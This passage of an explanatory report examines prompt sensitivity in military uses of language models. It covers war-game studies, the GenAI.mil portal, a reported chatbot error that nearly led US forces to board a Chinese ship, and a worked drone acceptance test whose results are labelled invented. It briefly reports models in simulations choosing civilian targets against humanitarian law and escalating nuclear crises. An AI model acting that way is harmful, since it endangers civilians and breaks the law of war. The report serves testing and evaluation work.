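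*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found much smaller effects from ordinary paraphrases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played simulated social dilemmas, games in which the moral choice could cost a player points. Three paraphrases of the prompt changed the average morality score by 1.8 percentage points and the average payoff by 2.1. The paper describes the models' behavior as highly consistent.

That check covered two game setups and averaged five runs for each wording. Averaging suits a study of a model's general tendencies, but it can hide changes in the single answer an officer would normally get. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because one compares individual responses while the other compares averages. They also tested different kinds of rewording, and stating a forecast as a loss changes its emphasis more than a neutral paraphrase does.

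### Simulations with many turns

In a long simulation, an early change can affect everything that follows. Suppose rewording a prompt changes a model's decision on 5% of turns, independently each time. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one changed decision is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After one decision changes, the other side may respond differently, and the simulations with the original and reworded prompts can diverge.

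Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of this kind with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models selected civilian targets, in breach of international humanitarian law, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Each model sometimes obeyed the rule and sometimes broke it, so a single trial run would be weak evidence of how a model behaves. The simulations were set in three regions and had several agents reacting to one another, so the rates don't show how much of the variation came from chance. Drinkall didn't set out to measure the effect of rewording.

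A scenario's wording can also push a model toward a particular result. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models lead opposing states through nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* summarizes the outcome as showing that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. But one of Payne's scenarios states that defeat would destroy the model's nation, and that "all options must be considered" in such a case. A human player might also take this as permission to consider a nuclear strike. Running the scenario several times with and without the sentence containing that phrase would show how much of the escalation comes from the wording rather than the crisis itself.

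## Reports and official guidance on military use

In the simulations, language models advised on invented crises. The best-documented uses in real armed forces are more routine, such as drafting memos and answering questions about regulations. Language models also support intelligence work and combat operations, but much less is public about those uses.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the US military's main portal for AI tools. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The portal added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff may use both for sensitive but unclassified information.

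The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly. In February 2026, the Department of War's press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over one million unique users. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the figure had reached 1.7 million by July, citing Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. On September 23, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the launch. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the weekly figure from the same remarks as "more than" 2 million.

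The July figure appears to count everyone who has ever used the portal, while the September figure counts people who used it in a single week. The department was still reporting 1.7 million users at the end of August, so either at least 300,000 people joined in about three weeks or the August figure was out of date. The September figure is about two-thirds of a workforce of 3 million. It doesn't show how much people use the portal, since someone who opened it once that week counts the same as someone who used it all day.

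If 2 million people each asked one question a week, and the wording of the question caused one wrong answer in every thousand, 2,000 people a week would get a wrong answer. Most of those errors would probably be harmless because most of the known tasks are clerical.

### What staff use it for

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages. Others doubted the accuracy of its answers. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how officials have also used the portal to produce reports to Congress.

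Some tools are closer to operations. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain describes two AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps) that his team built. One, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The other cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the developers and measure time saved, not accuracy.

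The Army has also built a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star for its recruiters, who can ask which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. Recruiters in different offices will ask about the same waiver in different words, and the Army's approved guidance should contain the answer. This makes the chatbot well suited to testing prompt sensitivity, because a tester could mark each reply right or wrong against that guidance.

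Staff Sgt. Star draws on a curated set of approved documents, which should reduce invented answers. But Ganesh and colleagues showed that the wording of a question can affect which document a program finds. The same could happen with Gemini on GenAI.mil, which checks its answers against stored Google search results. BGR reports that some service members distrust this feature.

### Several models in one portal

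GenAI.mil users can choose between models. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) cites a defense official who prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the platform's three models as a way to get a first, second and third opinion.

If the three models disagree, the user has good reason to check the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because different models can make the same mistake. A user who rephrases the question for each model also can't tell whether a different answer came from the model or from the phrasing.

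The experiments with templates showed that a prompt that works well with one model may not work with another. Edwards reports more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal, and such agents usually run on saved instructions, which act as prompt templates. If the department replaces or updates an agent's model, the agent may behave differently even if its instructions stay the same.

### Intelligence and operations

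Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified settings. According to Defense One (2026), Claude was part of the Maven Smart System at US Central Command. This Palantir product grew out of a project to help analysts search large amounts of video.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept limits beyond those set by law. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March, the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran. The dispute was about permitted uses, not prompt sensitivity, but it shows that a military can lose a model at short notice, and its staff would then have to check that their prompts still work on a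 replacement.

*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone's paper for the Australian Army, describes how soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a Palantir mobile app and received information selected by a language model. Someone typing on a phone near the front will probably make more typing errors than a tester at a desk, and such errors were among the most harmful changes in the experiments by Romanou and colleagues.

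### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led to a US military operation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

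Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of how this happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report.
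4. The analyst circulated the report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. One source said the false report "almost started a war". Officials discovered the chatbot's mistake when they examined the intelligence more closely shortly before the operation.

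CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The other outlets all rely on CNN's unnamed sources, so their articles don't independently confirm the story.

The incident shows how serious the consequences of a wrong output can be, but it isn't evidence that the wording of the prompt caused the error. One of CNN's sources described the error as a hallucination, meaning that the model generated made-up information. This can happen however the user words the prompt.

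To find out whether wording contributed to the false claim, investigators would need the analyst's prompt, the intelligence available to the chatbot and the same version of the model. They could run the original prompt many times and then try rewordings. If the original kept producing the claim and most rewordings didn't, wording would be a likely cause. If the claim appeared in only some runs of the same prompt, repeat variation would be the more likely cause. If it appeared under every wording, a test of prompt sensitivity would have missed the error because it was stable.

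The analyst's second use of AI made the mistake harder to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that the finished report was formatted like any other. Commanders treated it as accurate. They could not tell that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion, or ask whether it would have given the same answer to a differently worded question. Officials found the error by going back to the intelligence, a check that can catch errors whether or not they change with the wording of the question.

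### What US guidance asks of testers

The US military's guidebook on testing AI during development came out ten months before GenAI.mil. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that plan and run such tests. It gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components:

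- Their outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in the input can affect the output.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- Models can have an enormous number of adjustable parameters.
- The output depends on the training data in complex ways.

The first reason overlaps with repeat variation. The second includes prompt sensitivity but is broader. For example, for a program that recognizes vehicles in photographs, a small change might be a few altered pixels.

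The guidebook also says that developers tend to change these systems rapidly and that all of this makes it hard to generalize from particular tests. Suppose a team tries a planning tool on 200 requests, each in one wording, and experts accept 95% of the answers. That result applies to those 200 prompts and that version of the model. It doesn't show how the tool would handle the same requests in a soldier's own words, or how it will perform after the next update.

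The guidebook's first edition leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI, including language models, to future releases. Its executive summary names sensitivity to small changes as a problem but gives no measure or pass mark. A test team could cite the guidebook as a reason to examine prompt sensitivity but would need to find an acceptable level elsewhere.

Some of the guidebook's general advice still applies to language models. It advises testers to work with the people who write a system's requirements, so that a test can show whether the system meets them. A test can't show whether a tool is "robust to rewording" unless the requirement specifies which rewordings count, how to measure their effect and how much change is acceptable. A requirement that the tool give the same decision under ten specified wordings for at least 95% of requests would be testable, though whether 95%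 is enough would depend on the decision.

The guidebook also calls for early tests of "calibrated trust", which roughly means that people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Prompt sensitivity makes this harder to achieve because users rarely see how a tool would have answered a differently worded prompt.

Rules for testing a tool are separate from rules for checking its output in daily use. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Different parts of the government use different systems under different rules. The Maritime Executive, also citing CNN's sources, reports that the military has no standardized joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. The sources are unnamed, and individual commands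 may have their own rules. If the claims are accurate, an analyst could use a well-tested tool and still have no common procedure for checking its output.

### The case against commanding machines in ordinary language

Freestone argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines, and advises the Australian Army not to use language models for tasks that involve high trust or autonomous decisions. Freestone considers them relatively safe for low-stakes tasks, such as summarizing, translating and answering queries.

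In this argument, forms of communication differ in how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are and how much context the receiver needs. Commands in a programming language can be very complex, but each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out. In ordinary language, speakers leave much of their meaning to context, so a sentence such as "She didn't like those and we all know why" is unclear to anyone who missed the start of the conversation.

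Military communication falls between the two. Armed forces reduce misunderstanding by using standard vocabulary, call signs, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. Freestone accepts that some of these measures could make language models safer. But Freestone argues that even a model as reliable as communication between people would still be unsuited to high-stakes tasks, because people also misunderstand one another, sometimes with catastrophic results.

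Freestone also notes that from the 1960s, many programmers expected programming languages to become steadily more like ordinary language until anyone could instruct a computer without training. This didn't happen, mainly because ordinary language is ambiguous and depends on context. The precedent applies less well to language models, which now write working programs from ordinary requests. Unlike earlier software, they can often infer what a user means from context, although they can still infer the wrong thing.

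Prompt sensitivity is related to the ambiguity Freestone describes but differs from it. An ambiguous order has more than one reasonable interpretation, so two different responses to it may both be defensible. With prompt sensitivity, the response changes even though a person would understand both wordings the same way. The model answered the question about the actor who played Newman incorrectly, for example, even though the question was clear.

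Clearer language would therefore solve only part of the problem. More formal prompts don't always help either. He and colleagues found that a GPT-4 model scored far lower on programming problems when the prompt was in a structured data format instead of plain text, though the scoring may explain part of the difference.

The incident with the Chinese ship also raises doubts about sorting tasks into low and high stakes. The analyst asked a chatbot about a cargo manifest and then had AI format the findings. Freestone lists querying as a low-stakes task, and formatting a document sounds no riskier, but the stakes became high because commanders were prepared to act on the result. A rule based on the type of task would have allowed both steps, so a safer rule would also depend on who will use the output and for what.

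### The case for letting units manage the risk

Levinson (2025), a Space Force officer who previously ran technology companies, argues in *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* that small military units can manage the risk themselves. He says that no central evaluation can cover every task units will invent, and that careful prompt writing by people who know the subject is currently the best safeguard.

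Under his plan, each team would put one person in charge of quality. This person needs to know the team's subject well but doesn't need to understand algorithms. The main duties are to:

- agree with the team on what counts as success, including factual accuracy and the rate of made-up content;
- build a fixed test set of about 20 to 50 samples for each use;
- rerun it periodically and whenever the model or a prompt changes;
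- keep every prompt under version control, so that the team can return to an earlier version if results get worse;
- approve every output before anyone uses it in a briefing or other product.

The benchmark experiments give this approach some support. Pecher and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced prompt sensitivity on exam questions by naming the task and the permitted answers. Rerunning the tests after each update would also help with the rapid changes that worry the Department of Defense. The last duty might have prevented the report about the ship if the person approving it had compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest.

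Levinson doesn't report a trial of the plan. His main example comes from his former company, which was monitoring Chinese social media in 2019 when people began using slang to discuss a new illness without alerting the censors. An employee in a similar role caught conversations that the models had missed or misinterpreted. This shows the value of having an expert review the output, but it isn't evidence that better prompts make a model reliable.

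A test set of 20 to 50 samples is also too small to detect uncommon errors. A tool that gives a wrong answer to 2% of requests has a 36% chance of getting through 50 samples without a mistake, and a 67% chance of getting through 20. A 2% error rate may be tolerable in a weekly news summary, but probably not in reports that could lead to a foreign ship being boarded. A small team may not have time to prepare the hundreds of samples needed to rule out an error rate that high.

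The plan's biggest gap is that it doesn't include testing rewordings. Version control keeps the saved prompts the same, and the fixed test set measures how they perform on the same samples each time, but operators still write their own questions. If the test set contains "Which satellites changed orbit in the past 24 hours?" and an operator types "any sats move since yesterday", the team has no test result for the prompt the model received.

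## A prompt-sensitivity test for a military tool

Neither the Department of Defense guidebook nor Levinson's plan for small units explains how to test a tool with reworded requests. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes a tool that suits such a test. An agency wants to buy small drones to search disaster sites. Operators command each drone by text message, and a language model in the drone translates it into flight commands. Operators can type their messages but will more often dictate them to transcription software.

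### What the buyer can test

The agency is buying a finished product. It doesn't know which language model the drones use or what data the model was trained on, and it can't alter the system. The testers therefore can't use any measure that needs token probabilities or hidden states, and can only send messages and watch what the drones do. The agency can test the drones once, before committing to a large order.

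Chandrasekaran and colleagues take their definition of reliability from an international engineering standard, in which a reliable system does its job under stated conditions for a stated length of time. They interpret this to mean that a reliable language model gives consistent, coherent outputs in normal use, including when the wording of the input varies. However, they mention prompt sensitivity by name under robustness, a separate quality that concerns invalid inputs and difficult conditions.

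For the drone, ordinary rewording fits better under reliability, because an operator who says "hang a left" instead of "make a left turn" has still given a valid command. A badly garbled transcript is closer to a robustness problem. A test should cover both but report them separately, because failing on clear commands is a more basic fault.

The paper suggests testing the drone with commands that contain abbreviations, jargon, misspellings, extra spaces and different dialects. It surveys testing practice and reports no trial, so it doesn't specify how many commands to try or what result counts as a pass. The test in this section is one way to fill those gaps. All of its results and pass marks are invented.

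### Choose the commands and define harmful errors

The testers first collect 200 commands, ideally a random sample from real searches and training exercises. If they write the commands themselves, they may leave out the awkward ones. For each command, they describe the situation and write down the correct action before anyone runs the drone.

They also decide which errors would do harm. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a paper on models that operate software tools by voice, sorts errors into four types. The table applies them to the command "make a left turn after 50 ft".

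| Type of error | What the drone might do |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision about whether to act | Ask a needless question, or do nothing |
| Wrong action | Land |
| Missing or invalid detail | Turn left immediately |
| Wrong value | Turn left after 15 ft |

The same error can do more harm in some situations than in others. A drone that turns immediately over an open field wastes a minute, but the same turn beside a damaged building could hit a rescuer. The testers therefore rate the consequence of an error in each situation as minor, serious or dangerous.

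Sometimes the correct action is not to fly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the drone should recognize impossible commands, such as "fly through the debris", and ask for clarification when a message is ambiguous or risky. The testers should also count needless questions as errors, because otherwise a drone that answered every message with a question would appear perfectly safe.

### Collect wordings from operators

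Operators may not use the phrases the developer had in mind. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) makes this point about robots for the general public, and tests its robot model on phrasings from people as well as on standard, machine-written and deliberately difficult ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares two sets of reworded robot instructions and warns that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on which set was used.

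Testers can get natural wordings by showing operators a map and a goal, because operators might copy the wording of a written command. The operators should have different accents and levels of experience, and some should speak over a radio with rotor noise in the background. The testers then run the recordings through the transcription software that operators will use in the field.

Transcription errors can do more damage than rewording. In *Spoken Function Calling* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B chose the right software command 64.0% of the time from correct text but 49.0% from machine transcripts. The transcription software got about one word in seven wrong, and the most damaging errors involved names and numbers, which are common in search commands. At that error rate, a seven-word command would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong word, if errors were independent.

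In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), software transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" from a noisy recording, and the language model then chose the wrong object and action. *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025) tested a robot on commands that had missing keywords, were cut off, or included words from a second speaker. The robot's model handled a missing word well, but its accuracy fell significantly with severe cut-offs and mixed voices.

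For every recording, the testers should also keep an accurate transcript typed by a person. *Audio2Tool* (2026) runs models on both the machine transcript and the accurate one to isolate the effect of transcription errors. If the drone fails on the machine transcript but succeeds on the accurate one, the buyer needs better transcription. If it fails on both, the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in how the model handles that wording.

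### Have people check the meaning

People then check that each wording still asks for the same action. Three operators who didn't write the wordings and haven't seen the original command can each read a message and write down what the drone should do. The testers keep the wording if all three give the same action, direction and distance. This is stricter than asking whether two sentences mean roughly the same thing.

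| Message the drone receives | What readers think it should do | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Make a left turn after 50 ft | Turn left after 50 ft | Original wording |
| go fifty feet then hang a left | Turn left after 50 ft | Rewording |
| Make a left tern after 50 ft | Turn left after 50 ft | Rewording |
| Make a left turn after 15 ft | Turn left after 15 ft | Misheard-command set |
| Make a left turn after | Ask how far | Clarification set |

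The misheard number shows why the testers need separate sets. If the speech software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the message is still clear, so the language model can't detect the mistake. Counting this as prompt sensitivity would attribute the speech software's error to the language model. It is still a failure of the whole product, and a useful remedy is for the drone to repeat the distance back before it moves.

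An automatic check of meaning is quicker but can go wrong without anyone noticing. Bellibatlu and colleagues had models check whether their pairs of judging instructions were equivalent, and the result was a unanimous yes. But the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs instead of judging the text, so the team disregarded the result. A language model could still screen thousands of candidate wordings before people check the ones that remain.

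The testers sort the accepted wordings into ten styles, such as full sentences, radio shorthand and lightly garbled transcripts, with one wording of each command in each style. They can compare the styles fairly because every style covers the same 200 commands. Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't tell which of their instructions was more stable, because each instruction came with different items.

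### Run each wording three times and score the flight

Testing 200 commands in ten wordings each, with three runs per wording, takes 6,000 runs. Repeating each wording measures how much the results vary when the wording stays the same, a variation that *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) also notes in drones controlled by a language model. The testers should use the settings that operators will use, start each run from the same position and clear the model's memory of earlier messages.

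If each real flight took five minutes, 6,000 flights would take 500 hours. The agency could therefore ask the seller for a simulator that runs the same software as the drone, then repeat a sample of the commands with real drones to check that the simulator is realistic. Some buyers may need to make the simulator a condition of the purchase, because a finished drone may have no way to connect to one.

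The testers score what the drone does and ignore how it phrases any reply. A drone that replies "Turning left" and then turns right has failed. Valid output doesn't guarantee a completed mission either. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) tested pairs of small open models on a drone, with one model issuing movement commands and the other reporting whether an object was in view. In the pairs that used a DeepSeek model for movement, the vision models gave valid answers 98% to 100% of the time, but the drone completed at most 5% of its missions. The best pair completed only 40%.

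A program can score most runs from the drone's recorded position and heading. It needs sensible tolerances, since a rule that accepts only a turn at exactly 50 feet would mark a turn at 49 feet as wrong and repeat the scoring errors described earlier. Using a vision-language model to score a video of the flight would add another source of prompt sensitivity. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, on more than half of the benchmark, some models rated the same robot movement a success or a failure depending on whether the task description gave the action or the goal.

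### Report several results together

Suppose the drone takes the wrong action at least once on 24 of the 200 commands. It gets six of them wrong in all 30 runs, always in the same way. It gets another 12 wrong in every repeat of two wordings and right in every repeat of the other eight. It gets each of the last six wrong in only one run.

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all runs | 95.7% (5,742 of 6,000) |
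| Accuracy with the worst style of wording | 92.5% (555 of 600) |
| Commands right in every run | 88.0% (176 of 200) |
| Paraphrase agreement | 97.7% |
| Repeat agreement | 99.8% |

Paraphrase agreement is about two points below repeat agreement, so wording has an effect beyond the ordinary variation between repeats. The gap looks small because only 12 of the 200 commands, those that fail under two wordings, contribute to it. The six commands that always fail don't lower either kind of agreement.

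*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of prompt robustness, which is accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio misses changes that cancel out, such as when rewording fixes one task and breaks another. The testers should therefore also give the buyer a list of the 24 failed commands, with the wording and the drone's action in each failed run.

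### How much 200 commands can show

The failure rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. If the commands are a random sample, the usual approximate 95% interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.12 ± 0.045

The true rate could therefore be between about 7.5% and 16.5%. This rate is the share of commands that would fail at least once in a test like this one, with ten wordings and three repeats. The chance that any particular message fails is a separate figure, which was 4.3% in the invented results.

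If no command fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in the sample. If 1.5% of commands were faulty, the chance of drawing 200 good ones would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of commands gives a quick estimate of this bound.

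It would be a mistake to divide 3 by the 6,000 runs, which gives 0.05%. Runs of the same command are closely related. If the drone handles "turn left after 50 ft" correctly in 30 runs, that says little about whether it understands "circle the water tower". For an estimate of average accuracy, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is roughly

total runs / (1 + (runs per command − 1) × r)

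Here r is the correlation between runs of the same command. If r is 0.5, the 6,000 runs give about as much information as 387 independent runs. Doubling the number of wordings to 20 raises this to only 393, but doubling the number of commands raises it to 774. Each change adds 6,000 runs.

Extra wordings help find weaknesses in the commands already chosen. If 5% of the ways operators phrase a command make it fail, 10 random wordings will miss the problem about 60% of the time, and 20 about 36%. The same 6,000 runs could cover 600 commands with five wordings and two repeats. With no failures, the upper bound would then be about 0.5%. But if a command fails under two of the ten styles, testing five at random would have only a 78% chance of exposing it. The right balance depends on whether the buyer is more worried about untested commands or unusual phrasing.

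Commands can also be related. The 250 relevance items that Bellibatlu and colleagues used came from only 50 topics, so they carried less information than 250 unrelated items would. The team calculated its intervals by resampling whole items, keeping all the results for each item together, then repeated the calculation by source record. The drone's testers should likewise keep commands from the same search mission together when they resample.

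Published tests can also have very few tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases and five repeats of each task, but one of their two benchmarks had only 26 tasks. A type of failure that never appeared in those 26 tasks could still affect up to about 11% of similar tasks.

### Estimating many wordings with PromptEval

With 100 styles of wording instead of ten, the 200 commands would make 20,000 combinations, even before repeats. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, a 2024 paper, developed a method called PromptEval that estimates accuracy under every prompt template from a small share of the combinations. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest version:

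chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ is a number for how well the template works, and β is a number for how hard the question is. Suppose one template has a θ of 2 and another has a θ of 1. On a question with a β of 0, their chances of success are 88% and 73%. On a harder question with a β of 2, they are 50% and 27%.

For the drone, the steps would be:

1. Choose combinations of style and command so that every style and every command gets about the same number of runs. With 1,600 runs, each style would cover 16 commands.
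2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
3. Use the formula to predict the results of the untested combinations.
4. For each style, add the observed successes to the predicted ones and divide by the number of commands. If a style succeeds on 14 of its 16 commands and the predictions for the other 184 add up to 165.6, its estimated accuracy is 179.6/200, or 89.8%.
5. Rank the styles by estimated accuracy to find the median, the worst 5% and so on.

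More elaborate versions also use features of the wording, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results for one template help predict results for similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks, with 100 to 259 templates in the main experiments. With 200 runs per task, about 1% of all combinations, it usually estimated the median accuracy well. Accuracy for the best and worst templates was harder to estimate and usually needed more runs. The experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier, but the statistical method doesn't depend on the model's age.

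The simplest version of PromptEval assumes that a good template helps on every question, and it works less well when that isn't true. For example, a spoken style might cause errors on "climb to fifty feet" but not on "return home", because only the first contains a number that the software can mishear. The formula has no term for this interaction between style and command. Sadrieh's comparison of templates, described earlier, suggests that such interactions can matter a lot.

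The mathematical guarantee holds only if the formula describes the data correctly and the numbers of templates and questions keep growing. When Maia Polo and colleagues kept only a fifth of their templates, 20 in the case of MMLU, PromptEval was still better than averaging the available results, but by less. With ten styles, the drone's testers would do better to run every combination. Someone also has to choose the set of templates, which the paper leaves as an unsolved problem, and PromptEval can't estimate accuracy under a style that isn't in the set.

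The method is therefore most useful for screening. The testers could use 1,600 runs to estimate which of the 100 styles are weakest, then test those on all 200 commands, repeating each test. They shouldn't treat its predictions as evidence that dangerous errors are absent, because an untested combination could still send the drone into a crowd.

### Pass marks and dangerous failures

The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences. A buyer could set a separate limit for each level of harm and require the upper end of the interval to fall below it. These limits are invented:

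| Consequence | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Commands needed if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The drone searches the wrong side of a street first | 10% | About 30 |
| Serious | The drone crashes into an empty building | 1% | About 300 |
| Dangerous | The drone flies at a person | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The test of 200 commands is too small to show that the drone meets the limit for serious or dangerous errors, even if it makes no errors. The buyer could add commands for the riskiest situations and test those in a simulator. Other safeguards could prevent some errors. For example, separate software could stop the drone from flying within a set distance of people, whatever command the language model outputs.

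Requiring zero failures can also reject a good product. If the drone's true rate of serious failures were 0.5%, half the limit, it would still have a 78% chance of at least one serious failure in 300 commands and would then be rejected. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good product, but costs more.

Some buyers would prefer a single score that weights each failure by its consequence, because it makes products easy to compare. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of safety rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the rate of violations times their average weight. Applied to the drone's 24 failed commands, with 19 minor, 4 serious and 1 dangerous, the score would be

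1 − (19 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 200 = 0.961

A second drone with 31 minor failures and no others would get the same score, though most buyers would surely prefer it. Giving dangerous failures a weight of 100 would separate the two, but a score based on one observed failure would be very uncertain, and the choice of 100 would be hard to defend.

Rabanser and colleagues recognize this problem, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. They argue that averaging would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. The drone's buyer could do the same by rejecting any product that exceeds the dangerous limit, then using a weighted score to choose among the rest.

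The limits should also depend on how much a person checks the tool's output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. If the drone shows "turn left after 15 ft" and waits for approval, the operator has a chance to catch the error. The buyer should test this approval step with real operators before relaxing a limit, because people who approve hundreds of correct commands may stop reading them carefully.

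### Retest after every update

A new version of the language model can change how the drone responds, so the agency needs to repeat the test after every update. For a document tool that an agency retrains every six months, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend checks after each retraining, but their drone example allows for only one acceptance test. An agency that buys such a drone should therefore require the seller to announce updates and let the agency keep the old version until the new one passes. The same applies to updates of the transcription software and to a compressed version of the model that runs on cheaper hardware.

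A newer or larger model isn't necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newest generally handled paraphrases a little better than the older ones, but consistency across identical runs remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The testers should rerun the original commands and compare the results one by one. An update could fix ten commands and break ten others, leaving the failure rate at 12% while making the drone fail on commands that operators have learned to trust. The testers also need new commands each time, because a developer who has seen the old ones could tune the model to them. *Rephrase Before You Act* used eight tasks to develop its rules for rewording instructions and held back 12 others for the final evaluation. The agency could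 likewise keep some of its commands secret from the seller.
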